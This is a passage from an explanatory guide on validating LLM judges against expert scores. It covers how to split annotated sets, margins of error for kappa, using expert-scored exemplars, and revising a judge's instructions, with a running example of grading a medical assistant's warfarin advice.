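Experts may also disagree because the question put to the assistant is unclear. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Adding details such as the patient's age or the other medicines they take could therefore reduce disagreement, although these gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

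Some answers remain borderline even under a clear rubric. If two of three doctors accept "see a doctor if the headache gets worse" as an emergency warning, a majority vote records a pass and discards the disagreement. The developers could instead record that two-thirds of the doctors passed the answer and compare that fraction with how often the judge passes it over repeated runs. They would also need a rule for using these scores, such as holding back any answer that at least a third of the doctors would fail.

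*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) goes further and recommends that raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable. A doctor who thinks both pass and fail are defensible can choose both. In the paper's test, five judges rated text for toxicity. The judge chosen by the usual validation method, which assumes one correct label per item, performed 34% worse than the one chosen by the paper's method. Toxicity is more subjective than most medical criteria, so the gain may be smaller for a medical assistant.

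A clearer rubric or a distribution of scores is not enough when experts want different things. In a study by Jafari and colleagues, psychiatrists rated how well responses handled a chatbot's limits. One gave high marks only to responses that reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases. A judge calibrated to the average, 3, would learn a rule that neither psychiatrist supports.

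The developers could split this dimension into two factual criteria, whether the response says it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. The psychiatrists could probably agree on both, and whoever is responsible for the chatbot could then decide which to require. If the standards can't be separated this way, developers can keep each expert's scores separate and test the judge against each set.

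### Dividing the set

Developers should divide the annotated answers before anyone works on the judge. With 100 answers, they might do it like this:

| Part | Answers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars | 5 | Show the judge expert scores and reasons |
| Development items | 45 | Find errors, revise the instructions, fit the score mapping |
| Held-out set | 50 | Test the finished judge |

The development items and the held-out set should each include some answers chosen at random and some chosen deliberately. A team that needs a reliable score mapping may want more development items, since RULERS matched human scores on summaries less closely with 50 scored texts than with 200.

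If the exemplars in the judge's prompt are also in the test, the judge can copy the experts' scores for them. With five exemplars among 50 test answers, a judge that copies those five scores and agrees with the doctors on 80% of the other answers would appear to agree 82% of the time. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) avoided this by choosing five essays from across the range of human marks as exemplars and removing them from the test, which left 275 of the original 300 marks. Google's guide tells developers to put a few labelled samples in the prompt and then measure the judge on the labelled dataset. It doesn't tell them to leave those samples out, though its final test uses 15 to 20 fresh ones.

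Tuning a judge's prompt on the test answers can inflate its measured agreement with experts. Suppose developers try ten prompts on the same 50 answers graded by doctors, and each prompt's true rate of agreement with the doctors is 80%. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best prompt would score about 89% on average, by luck alone. Real prompts share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but the winning score will still tend to be too high.

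Similar answers can also leak information between parts of the set. If five assistants answer the warfarin question and their answers are split across parts, the developers may write an instruction about that headache and then test the judge on the same headache. All answers to a question should therefore go into the same part.

After clinicians scored the 75 conversations in *PatientAgentBench*, the researchers used the disagreements between the clinicians and the LLM judges to refine the rubrics. This was a sensible use of expensive annotations, but those conversations could no longer serve as an independent test of the refined rubrics.

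### How many answers the experts should score

The margin of error for kappa shows how much precision a larger set buys. A common approximation for the 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*ₒ(1 − *p*ₒ)/*n*) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the raw agreement, *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance and *n* is the number of answers. In the 50-answer example, *p*ₒ is 0.80 and *p*ₑ is 0.577, so

margin = 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/50) / 0.423 = 0.26

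The table shows what would happen with other sample sizes if the agreement stayed the same.

| Answers | Margin | Range for a kappa of 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.11–0.94 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.27–0.79 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.34–0.71 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.40–0.66 |
| 800 | 0.07 | 0.46–0.59 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many answers. With 50 answers, the developers can be fairly sure that the judge does better than chance, but they can't tell whether it would reach 0.61. With 20 answers, as in Google's final test, they would know very little. Real studies have similar margins. The kappa of 0.40 in *What Users Cannot See* came from 60 responses and had a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.64.

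Collecting more ratings of the same answers doesn't replace rating more answers. *Transforming Expert Insight into Scalable AI Assessment* collected 60 expert ratings of AI-written training material at Amazon, but for only 13 samples. The extra ratings make the expert standard for those samples more reliable, but they provide no evidence about how the judge would handle other samples.

The number of answers experts need to annotate depends on the goal. If developers only want to find a judge's most common mistakes, 30 to 50 answers with good rationales are probably enough. Choosing between two judges whose kappas differ by 0.10 may take several hundred, although scoring the same answers with both judges makes the comparison more precise.

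For a judge that decides which answers reach patients, the number of bad answers in the sample matters more than the total. The specificity of 0.59 in the 50-answer example comes from only 17 unacceptable answers, so its margin of error is about 0.23. Reducing that to 0.10 would take about 93 unacceptable answers. The doctors would have to read about 270 answers to find that many if they failed 34% of them, but nearly 1,900 if they failed only 5% of a random sample, so in practice the developers would have to search for failures.

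Checking that a judge meets a strict safety requirement takes many examples of dangerous answers, even if the judge makes no mistakes. To establish with 95% confidence that a judge misses fewer than 5% of dangerous answers, experts would have to label about 60 of them, and the judge would have to catch them all.

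## Showing the judge how experts scored

The simplest way to use expert scores is to put a few scored answers in the judge's prompt as examples. If it isn't clear whether "see a doctor if it gets worse" counts as an emergency warning, an example can settle this by showing an answer with those words, the doctors' verdict and their reason. Developers can replace an example in minutes because the model doesn't need retraining.

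### How ShotJudge works

ShotJudge, the grading method in *Xpertbench*, shows the judge an expert-scored answer to a task before the judge grades other answers to it. GPT-5 writes this example answer. Experts in the field, who don't know which model wrote it, mark it against each criterion in the task's rubric and give a reason for every verdict. More senior experts then check the verdicts and reasons, partly to remove individual quirks.

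The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the task, the rubric, and GPT-5's answer with the experts' verdicts and reasons. It is instructed to follow the experts' reasoning when it grades another model's answer, and it marks each criterion as met or unmet.

In the warfarin case, GPT-5 might advise against ibuprofen and add "see a doctor if the headache gets worse". The doctors would mark the emergency criterion as unmet and give their reason. If another assistant then wrote "contact your GP if the pain continues", the judge would have a similar example to support marking that criterion as unmet again.

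This takes so much expert time that ByteDance did it for only 245 of the 1,346 tasks, sampled across fields. With an average of 17 criteria per task, that is about 4,200 verdicts with reasons, before the senior review. But the experts only have to do it once per task. ByteDance used the 245 marked answers to grade about 3,400 new answers from 14 models.

### What the 52% result means

ByteDance measured ShotJudge's agreement with experts as

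share of cases where they agree − share where they disagree

The result was 52%. If every case counted as either an agreement or a disagreement, the judge agreed with the experts 76% of the time and disagreed 24%. If some cases were ties that counted as neither, agreement could have been as low as 52%, with no disagreements.

The measure doesn't correct for chance. In the 50-answer example, the judge would score 80% − 20% = 60%, but a judge that passed every answer would still score 66% − 34% = 32%.

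ByteDance says the measure penalises cases where the judge's preference reverses the expert's, so it seems to compare pairs of answers. A judge that was too strict with every answer could then score 100%, so the result doesn't confirm the leaderboard percentages, where Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 66.2%. It also gives little evidence about small differences, such as the 1.4 points between Claude and second-placed GPT-5.4.

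The paper reports that ShotJudge did significantly better than judges without exemplars, but it doesn't give results for those judges, so readers can't tell how much the exemplars helped. Most of ShotJudge's performance may come from the detailed rubrics. The paper also doesn't report how many cases it compared or how often two experts agreed.

The missing baseline matters because Gemini 2.5 Pro came last of the 14 models on these tasks, with 38.2%, so it probably needed help to recognise a good answer. GPT-5 was also one of the 14. If its graded answers resembled its exemplar answers, the judge could have copied the experts' verdicts more easily for GPT-5 than for the other models.

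### Exemplars compared with rescaled scores

Developers could instead leave the prompt alone and adjust the judge's scores afterwards. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared this with using exemplars, as part of a larger study of 42 judges and answers in Indian languages.

They first tested whether agreement among judges is a sign that they are right. Three people and five LLM judges scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

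| What they scored | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer did the task | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Natural, grammatical language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Made-up content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On the last two, judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but agreed with people much less. The "geometry" in the title refers to treating each set of scores as a vector. The correlation between two sets is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so a judge whose scores are at 90 degrees to the human scores has no correlation with them.

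Averaging several judges helped only up to a point. For natural language, one judge's correlation with the mean of two people's scores was about 0.25, the average of five judges reached about 0.38, and the third person reached 0.43. The researchers estimate that even an unlimited number of such judges would reach only about 0.40. They recommend adding human-rated exemplars in such cases instead of more judges.

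Their evidence for exemplars comes from 405 answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. People had rated each answer from 0 to 2 on clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The main judge was Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. When a trained version had three human-rated exemplars in its prompt, its scores had a correlation of 0.184 with the human ratings.

For comparison, the researchers took trained versions of Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 without exemplars and rescaled their scores. For each criterion, they multiplied the judge's scores by one number and added another, choosing both numbers to fit a set of human-rated items. They then measured the correlation on the remaining items.

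| Human-rated items used for rescaling | Sarvam-M | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original scores) | 0.136 | 0.154 |
| 5 | 0.044 | – |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 40 | 0.112 | 0.109 |
| 80 | 0.131 | 0.132 |
| 160 | 0.144 | 0.150 |

With fewer than about 40 items, the results varied so much that the 95% interval included zero. Even 160 items barely improved Sarvam-M's correlation and didn't improve Gemma's, and neither judge came close to 0.184.

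However, correlation is the wrong measure for much of what rescaling is meant to fix. Within a single criterion, adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation. Rescaling could raise the overall correlation only by adjusting the four criteria relative to each other, and a poor fit on a few items could easily lower it. So the study gives good evidence that rescaling can't fix how a judge orders answers, but it doesn't test whether rescaling can correct how strictly the judge scores them.

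Exemplars worked about as well without any training. The original Sarvam-M rose from 0.106 to 0.184 when its prompt included up to three exemplars for each language and criterion, or at most 36 in all. Versions trained on 5,683 human labels but given no exemplars reached only 0.119 to 0.127. Exemplars also raised Gemma 3 from 0.124 to 0.166, but barely helped Aya Expanse, which went from 0.011 to 0.019.

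All these correlations are low. A correlation of 0.184 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the human ratings (0.184² = 0.034), and GPT-5.5's correlation was even lower, at 0.123. Exemplars improved Sarvam-M but didn't make it a reliable judge of health advice.

### Exemplars from the same task or from other tasks

An example for the warfarin question can show the judge how strict the doctors are and what they expect on this topic, while an example about a rash can show only how strict they are.

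The clearest evidence that this matters comes from machine translation. In *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One*, Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro mark errors in translations. Its prompt contained other systems' translations in which professional annotators had marked the errors. The table shows how well the judge's marks matched the annotators', as an F1 score averaged over several language pairs.

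| Exemplars | 2023 test | 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| Other translations of the same passage | 0.516 | 0.356 |
| Translations of various passages | 0.347 | 0.245 |
| Translations of one different passage | 0.271 | 0.200 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did much better with exemplars from the same passage. These are old models, and the method may work better for translation than for open medical questions, because different translation systems often make the same mistake in the same sentence, while answers to an open medical question vary more.

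A test with newer models found no advantage for related exemplars. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, asked LLM judges to find the best of four answers to each of 1,753 questions. GPT-5.4 was right 71.7% of the time without an exemplar and 72.4% with one good answer as an exemplar, whether the exemplar came from the same category of question or a different one. But the exemplar always answered a different question, and the model had scored it itself, so the judge had no expert standard to learn from.

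Providing exemplars for every task is practical when the tasks are fixed, as in a benchmark. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), a study of how models judge search results, cites earlier advice to use many examples from the same query but calls this impractical for a large collection of queries. A medical assistant has the same problem because its users keep asking new questions. The doctors could prepare exemplars for common or dangerous topics, such as blood thinners, and use a general set for everything else.

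### How many exemplars to use

The first few examples usually help most. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026), models sorted texts by reading level. One example per level raised the average rank correlation with the correct levels from 0.603 to 0.646. Further examples didn't raise the correlation, but they kept increasing the share of texts assigned exactly the right level.

Text length also seems to matter. On the test set with the longest texts, the correlation fell with every added example, from 0.797 to 0.751, while on the one with the shortest texts it rose from 0.553 to 0.642. This is a reason to be cautious about adding examples when judging research reports, since even a few could make the prompt extremely long.

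Models that reason before they answer may need exemplars less. In the same study, the first exemplar per level added 0.080 to the correlation for models that gave a score directly, but only 0.016 for reasoning models.

Other results differ by task. In translation, Finkelstein and colleagues found that three exemplars from the same passage were enough to beat the best existing metric, and that accuracy kept rising with up to seven exemplars for English–German and twelve for Chinese–English. Mukherjee and colleagues saw little difference between two exemplars (0.178) and three (0.184). According to *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings* (2025), several examples worked significantly better than one for judging simplified texts. But that study used model size as a stand-in for quality, testing whether judges ranked larger models' output higher.

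Sometimes examples don't help. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges on 20 sets of human labels. A judge passed if replacing one of three people's labels on each item with its own didn't lower agreement within the group by more than a small margin. Judges passed in 37.3% of cases without examples and 35.3% with them. With examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate rose from 65% of datasets to 80%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's fell from 41% to 29%. Each model's change comes from only two or three datasets, so chance may explain it. Developers should compare the judge with and without examples on their development items before paying for more examples.

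### Which scores the exemplars should have

If every exemplar is a good answer, the exemplars don't show the judge how experts separate good answers from weaker ones. A common solution is to choose exemplars from across the scale. The largest effect from this approach appears in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, where five LLM judges marked physics essays out of 100 using exemplars from the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the human marks.

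| | Marking guidance only | Guidance and exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Average mark from the judges (human average 66.3) | 53.6 | 64.0 |
| Average error of the judges' mean mark | 12.9 | 3.2 |
| Rank correlation with human marks | −0.04 | 0.03 |

The exemplars largely corrected the judges' strictness but didn't help them tell better essays from worse ones. The judges' marks also became less spread out than the human marks, with a standard deviation of 4.3 compared with 6.1. A judge that gave every essay roughly the typical mark would get a similar result.

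The human markers didn't rank the essays consistently either. The rank correlation between two markers averaged 0.054, so the judges had almost no shared ordering to learn. This case is extreme, but it means that a fall in average error isn't enough to show that exemplars have worked. Developers should also check the rank correlation between the judge and the experts, and whether the experts agree with each other.

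Exemplars chosen for an even spread of overall scores can still leave out some kinds of answer, because two answers may both score 3 out of 5, one for being unsafe and the other for being muddled. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) deals with this by grouping stories with similar scores across several dimensions and choosing representative exemplars from the groups. It draws the exemplars from 20% of a set of 97 stories and uses the other 80% to validate the judge.

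A bad exemplar may be more useful than a good one. In Lail and Markham's test, the judge was right 73.8% of the time with a bad answer as its exemplar and 72.4% with a good one, but the margin of error for such figures was about two points. The bad exemplar's benefit disappeared when the researchers averaged eight scores for each answer, as the judge was then right 81.7% of the time with it and 81.5% with no exemplar.

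ShotJudge can't choose its exemplars this way, because the experts mark whatever GPT-5 wrote. If GPT-5 met a criterion, the exemplar shows the judge a pass but not a fail. For the medical assistant's mandatory criteria, it would be better to show one answer that barely passes and one that narrowly fails.

### Whether the experts' reasons help

The experts' reasons should help the judge apply a verdict to answers that are worded differently. But none of these studies compared a judge given the same exemplars with and without the reasons, and ByteDance didn't test ShotJudge without them.

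The closest comparison is in the translation study. Exemplars from the same passage helped both when the judge marked the position, type and severity of each error and when it only gave a score from 0 to 100. The judge did better when it marked errors, but its output format differed as well as the exemplars, so the extra detail in the exemplars may not be the cause.

Long expert reports are awkward to use as examples for an LLM judge. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) points out that two experts never write the same report on an article, so the judge has no single correct report to imitate. ShotJudge's reasons are easier to follow because each one explains a single verdict.

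Showing the judge a wrong reason could do more harm than showing it none. In the physics study, the judges also marked 1,151 short questions when given no solution, the correct solution, or one that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, for example by changing a sign. The average error was 12.7% of the available marks without a solution, 8.3% with the correct one and 31.6% with the corrupted one. On five questions, all five judges gave zero to an answer that human markers had considered fully correct, because they followed the corrupted solution instead of checking the physics. They might do the same with a mistaken expert verdict, so ShotJudge's senior review is probably worth the effort, at least for safety criteria.

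### Copying the exemplar or the expert

A judge can score well by copying, especially when the exemplar answers the same question. Finkelstein and colleagues measured this with a simple program, the "Parrot", which marked a phrase in a new translation as an error whenever annotators had marked the same phrase in an exemplar. The Parrot's F1 score was 0.276 for English–German and 0.365 for Chinese–English, while the judge scored 0.457 and 0.575, so the judge was doing more than copying. It found errors that weren't in the exemplars, and it often didn't mark a phrase that had been an error in an exemplar but was correct in the new translation.

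The judge picked up the habits of individual annotators. When one annotator supplied the exemplars and another supplied the test marks, its scores fell to 0.308 and 0.388, about the same as with exemplars from various passages. If one doctor supplies both the exemplars and the test scores, the judge may seem to match medical opinion when it only matches that doctor. The exemplars should reflect the standard the panel has agreed on, and the test should include other doctors' scores.

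Judges may also treat an exemplar as the only acceptable way to answer. The physics study found signs of this when judges were shown correct solutions. The solutions reduced the number of wrong answers that all five judges gave full marks from 13 to 2, but the number of correct answers that all five gave zero rose from 9 to 12. In some of these cases, the judges rejected a reasonable estimate or a valid explanation that used different words. The numbers are small, but the same could happen if the only passing exemplar says "call an ambulance" and a new answer says "go to A&E immediately".

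It helps to include passing exemplars that differ in wording, length and layout, along with a polished answer that fails. Developers can also rewrite an exemplar in another style, keep the experts' verdicts and have the judge regrade the development items. If many scores change, the judge is probably responding to the exemplar's style.

### The order of the exemplars

The order of exemplars can matter, as the order of criteria does. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025), a study of prompting in general, cites earlier research in which reordering the examples could reduce a model from leading performance to random guessing. Adding examples improved performance but didn't make it much less variable. Current judges may be less sensitive to order, and ShotJudge avoids the problem by using only one exemplar.

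Developers who use several examples can shuffle them between runs and average the scores, as they can with the order of the score descriptions. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* varies which examples are in the prompt. Each time the model rescores an article, its prompt usually contains a different combination of examples, chosen from two articles at each of four quality levels. Averaging the runs makes the score depend less on any one example, but the experts have to prepare eight examples instead of four.

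## Revising the judge's instructions where it disagrees with experts

A judge with good exemplars will still disagree with the experts on some answers. Developers can use those disagreements to find out which of its instructions need changing. They work in a loop:

1. Run the judge on the development items, and have it give a verdict and a written reason for each criterion.
2. List every verdict that differs from the experts' and group the list by criterion.
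3. Read the answers and both sets of reasons, and decide whether the rubric, the judge or the expert's label is at fault.
4. Make the smallest edit that would fix the problem.
5. Rerun the judge on all the development items, including those it got right.
6. Stop when further edits bring no clear gain.

Grouping the errors can reveal a pattern that no single error would. In an example from *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), a model scored how specific students' goals were in ten conversations. It matched the reference label in three and scored one point too high in the other seven. This pattern suggests that the prompt didn't define how specific a goal had to be for each score. After several rounds of revision, Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, reached 0.894.

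### Deciding what is at fault

When the judge and an expert disagree, either may be wrong, so a second expert can score the answer without seeing either verdict. If the two experts read the criterion differently, the rubric is unclear and the experts need to rewrite it. If they agree and the wording plainly covers the case, the judge misapplied it. Sometimes the label is wrong because the first expert overlooked a sentence. The second expert should also rescore some undisputed answers, so that the corrections don't all favour the judge.

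*SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of conversations about scientific computing, had a stricter policy for its human annotator. The annotator first scored five practice cases. Where the scores differed from those the benchmark's creators had agreed on, the creators changed the rubric's wording and kept their own scores. That works if the creators know what they meant, but if one of their scores was a mistake, the new wording will build that mistake into the rubric.

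The judge's written reason can show what kind of edit would help. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, describe a HealthBench criterion that an answer meets only if it doesn't ask the user follow-up questions. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an answer that consisted entirely of such questions. The model correctly explained that the answer failed the first step, but then marked the criterion as met. The error came in turning the finding into a verdict, so a longer definition of "follow-up question" wouldn't fix it. Developers could instead ask whether the answer contains follow-up questions and have a program reverse the result. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict but returned only a score, so nobody can tell whether it made the same mistake.

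### One disagreement from the medical assistant

Suppose the 50 answers in the earlier example are development items. The judge passed seven that the doctors failed, and five of those seven disagreements concern this criterion:

> Names at least one warning sign, such as a sudden, severe headache, and tells the user to seek emergency care.

One of the five answers advises, "If the headache is severe, see a doctor today." The judge passes it because it names a warning sign and urges prompt care, but the doctor fails it because a bleed in the brain can't wait for an appointment. A second doctor, who hasn't seen either verdict, fails it too. Three of the other answers give similar advice. The doctors agree on what they meant, but the judge treats any urgent medical care as emergency care.

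In the fifth answer, however, the doctor missed the last line, which tells the user to call an ambulance if the pain comes on suddenly. The label should therefore change, and the instructions should stay the same.

The developers could add that "see a doctor today" doesn't count, but the judge might then accept "book an appointment this afternoon". They need a rule that covers both, so they propose this version, and the doctors approve it:

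> Names at least one warning sign, such as a sudden, severe headache, and tells the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department immediately. Advice to see a doctor, even on the same day, does not meet this criterion.

On the rerun, the judge correctly fails the four answers. But it also fails an answer it had passed before, which says "get to hospital straight away". The doctors consider that good enough, so the developers add "or gives the same advice in other words" after "immediately". They would have missed this error if they had rerun the judge on only the disputed answers.

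After the second edit, the judge and the doctors agree on 45 of the 50 answers, up from 40, and kappa rises from 0.53 to 0.77. One of the five gains came from correcting a label. The developers also wrote the edits to fix these particular answers, so they don't know how well the judge would do on new ones.

### When to stop

Each round of revision fits the instructions more closely to the development items, and eventually to quirks that other items don't share. Small gains are also hard to distinguish from noise. With 45 development items, one changed verdict moves raw agreement by 2.2 percentage points. If 5% of the judge's verdicts change when developers rerun the same prompt, about two will change without any edit.

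Choosing between versions of the instructions is safer when the comparison uses items that nobody used to write the edits. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, automated this for judges at Netflix. Their system revises the rubric using one set of examples and scores each version on a second set. It stops when the scores are high enough or after a maximum number of rounds, and keeps the best version, which may not be the last. The researchers then test that version on a third set.

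Netflix had about 900 labelled examples. A team with 45 could set aside only ten or fifteen for choosing between versions of the judge's instructions, which is too few to tell similar versions apart. It would probably do better to limit itself to two or three rounds of revision and edit only to fix problems that appear in more than one answer.

### What an unrevised judge taught another system

A judge's errors can spread when another system learns from its verdicts. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) developed an AI facilitator for online discussions in which three people had to choose a charity, divide money or debate a policy. The facilitator followed a playbook of written rules, which began empty and to which a language model kept proposing changes. An LLM judge compared what the facilitator would do at a given moment under the old and new versions, including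 whether it would stay silent.

With the first rubric, the judge's kappa with human annotators was only 0.29. Training on its verdicts produced a rule that the facilitator must speak each time participants have sent a fixed number of messages. None of the annotators had endorsed this rule.

To improve the rubric, the researchers sampled 50 moments from the discussions. Twenty annotators each compared two possible reactions at ten of these moments, so every moment received four votes. A reaction needed three votes to win, and a two–two split counted as a tie. The researchers then compared the judge's choices with these votes and found that the annotators seemed to consider the state of the discussion first. A facilitator can stay quiet for a long time while people are debating well, but should speak up quickly if they are confused.

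Under the revised rubric, the judge must choose one of six states, such as "productive", "confused" or "stalled", and quote evidence for it before considering either reaction. The rubric also caps the score of a message with certain faults. For example, a message that misdescribes the discussion can get at most 2 out of 5 for content.

Kappa rose to 0.70, with raw agreement of 80%. The judge matched the annotators at every moment where they had a majority, so all ten disagreements were ties where the judge picked a winner.

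The kappa of 0.70 is probably too high. Liu and colleagues measured it on the same 50 moments they had used to revise the rubric, and they don't mention a separate test. Parts of the rubric also seem to come from particular conversations, such as a warning about agreement that follows remarks like "this is a tough one". Still, the margin of error is about 0.17, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 0.29.

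The researchers later used the trained facilitator in 462 live discussions. Participants reported less friction than in an earlier study with hand-written facilitator instructions (1.42 against 1.60 on a five-point scale). But the share of agreed deals in which the amounts didn't add up to the full sum rose from 2.3% to 8.7%. This increase could be due to chance, and the comparison wasn't randomised. If it is real, a judge that matches people's votes on single moments can still miss problems that matter at the end of a discussion.

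### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Comparing only verdicts can hide a judge's mistakes. Suppose an answer about warfarin lacks an emergency warning and explains the bleeding risk unclearly. The doctors fail it for the missing warning, and the judge fails it for the unclear explanation. The verdicts match, but the judge might pass the next answer that omits the warning but explains the risk clearly.

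Kong and colleagues' method, Reasoning-Aligned Rubric Tuning, counts it as an error when the judge agrees with a human rater's fail verdict but for a different reason. Their judges check short messages that tell Netflix members why they might like a title. Human raters had passed or failed each message and given a reason for every fail. When a rater and the judge both fail a message, a second model, the "meta-judge", compares their reasons. A third model then rewrites the rubric using the wrong verdicts and the mismatched reasons.

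The system scores each version of the rubric as

score = 3 × specificity + sensitivity + reasoning agreement

where reasoning agreement is the share of all the messages failed by people that the judge also fails for a matching reason. In the 50-answer example, the doctors failed 17 answers and the judge failed ten of those. If its reason matched the doctors' on only six, its reasoning agreement would be 6/17, or 0.35. The score would be 3 × 0.59 + 0.91 + 0.35 = 3.03 out of a possible 5. Specificity has three times the weight because a bad message that gets through reaches members, while a good one that the judge rejects only goes back for revision.

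The judge's explanations matter to Netflix because when the judge rejects a message, the system gives the judge's reason to the model that wrote it, which then tries again. A wrong reason would make that model fix the wrong thing. In the warfarin case, the model might improve its explanation and still leave out the warning.

The researchers compared their full method, which also used the reasons, with a version that used only wrong verdicts. They tuned judges for three mandatory criteria and repeated the experiment on eight splits of the data. On one criterion, the full method raised specificity more but lowered sensitivity. On another, the full method improved specificity, while the verdict-only version lowered it so much in every round that the system went back to roughly the original rubric. On the third, the original rubric was already close to the maximum, and the two methods did equally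 well.

Human raters agreed with the meta-judge on 98.6% of 300 pairs of reasons. But deciding whether two reasons match is easier than judging a message, so this doesn't mean the main judge is equally accurate. The method also can't detect when the judge passes a message for the wrong reason, because it compares reasons only for failures.

A revision loop based on disagreements also misses flaws in the rubric that the judge and the raters both follow. Netflix's weekly human reviews found messages that met every mandatory criterion but were still confusing. When such a pattern recurs, the company's writing experts revise the guidelines for both the raters and the judge.

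### When revision isn't enough

It is hard to tell whether a judge is improving if the expert standard keeps changing. In *TRACE2EVAL* (2026), Shi, Jie and colleagues therefore revised the human rubric before revising the judge's instructions. Their judge scores the work of AI coding agents from 0 to 2 on 11 dimensions, such as whether the code runs and how readable it is.

Two software developers scored each piece of work independently, and the researchers clarified the score descriptions where the two disagreed. A third developer then read both sets of scores and reasons, inspected the work and set a final reference score. After that, the researchers kept the reference scores, dimensions and weights fixed and changed only the judge's instructions. The new instructions specified what evidence to look at, how serious a defect had to be for each score, and which dimension each defect belonged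 to, so that the judge wouldn't penalise it twice.

The table shows kappa on 56 pieces of work after these revisions.

| Dimension | Between the two developers | Between the judge and a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Code runs | 0.622 | 0.283 |
| Does what the user asked | 0.303 | 0.075 |
| Architecture | 0.317 | 0.306 |
| Readability | 0.000 | −0.028 |
| Weighted average of all 11 | 0.341 | 0.144 |

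The judge's average kappa against the final reference scores was 0.173, compared with 0.542 for the developers. This measure favors the developers, because the third developer had seen the other two's scores. But the judge also did worse in the direct comparison, apparently on the same work the researchers had used to revise its instructions.

Shi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the judge can partly replace human graders. They note that it agreed with the reference 93.0% of the time on whether work was at least partly usable, about as often as the developers did. But if nearly all the work was usable, a judge could reach a similar figure by never giving a zero. The kappa results support using this judge to assess architecture more than to decide whether an agent did what the user asked.

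The developers agreed little with each other on several dimensions, and on readability their agreement was no better than chance. Unusually similar scores can lower kappa, but the descriptions may also have still been too vague.

### Revising without expert labels

Expert labels are expensive, so developers might try using disagreements among several judges instead. If five judges interpret a criterion differently, its wording is probably unclear, and a language model could rewrite it. Han and Kim tested this idea in a preregistered study.

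The researchers split each rubric into clauses and had five judges from three companies apply them to a development set. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human labels. They compared the judges' scores under the original and edited rubrics on three datasets. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Dataset | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
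|---|---|---|
| News summaries (SummEval) | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Chat about set topics (USR) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On news summaries, the judges clearly agreed more with each other, but their agreement with the human experts didn't detectably change. None of the changes on the other two datasets was significant after the researchers corrected for nine comparisons.

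They also applied the same kind of edit to an equal number of randomly chosen clauses from the rest of the rubric. On summaries, this barely changed agreement among the judges, so choosing the contested clauses mattered for consensus. But on all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly higher after the random edits than after the targeted ones, though those differences could be due to chance.

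Judges can agree with each other more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose three judges of the medical assistant accept "see a doctor today" as an emergency warning and two don't. An editor could make them agree by rewriting the criterion either to allow the phrase or to forbid it. Only the doctors' labels or reasons show which version is right.

Han and Kim didn't test edits based on labels, so the study doesn't prove that labels would have solved the problem. It also doesn't rule out a small improvement in agreement with people. On HealthBench, the edits affected only 15% of the evaluation items, so even a useful edit might have made little difference overall.

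Disagreement among judges can still save experts time. Developers could run several judges on hundreds of unlabelled answers, find the criteria they disagree on most often, and ask the doctors to settle a few examples of each. Developers would also need expert labels on some answers where the judges agree, to catch mistakes the judges share.

### Whether matching reasons show expert judgement

A judge's persuasive reason for a verdict is weak evidence that the verdict is right. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences and written reasons for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, then tested 12 judges on them. The judges could write reasons that fully supported their verdicts even when people had preferred the other answer. Asking the judges for reasons also didn't consistently improve their agreement with people.

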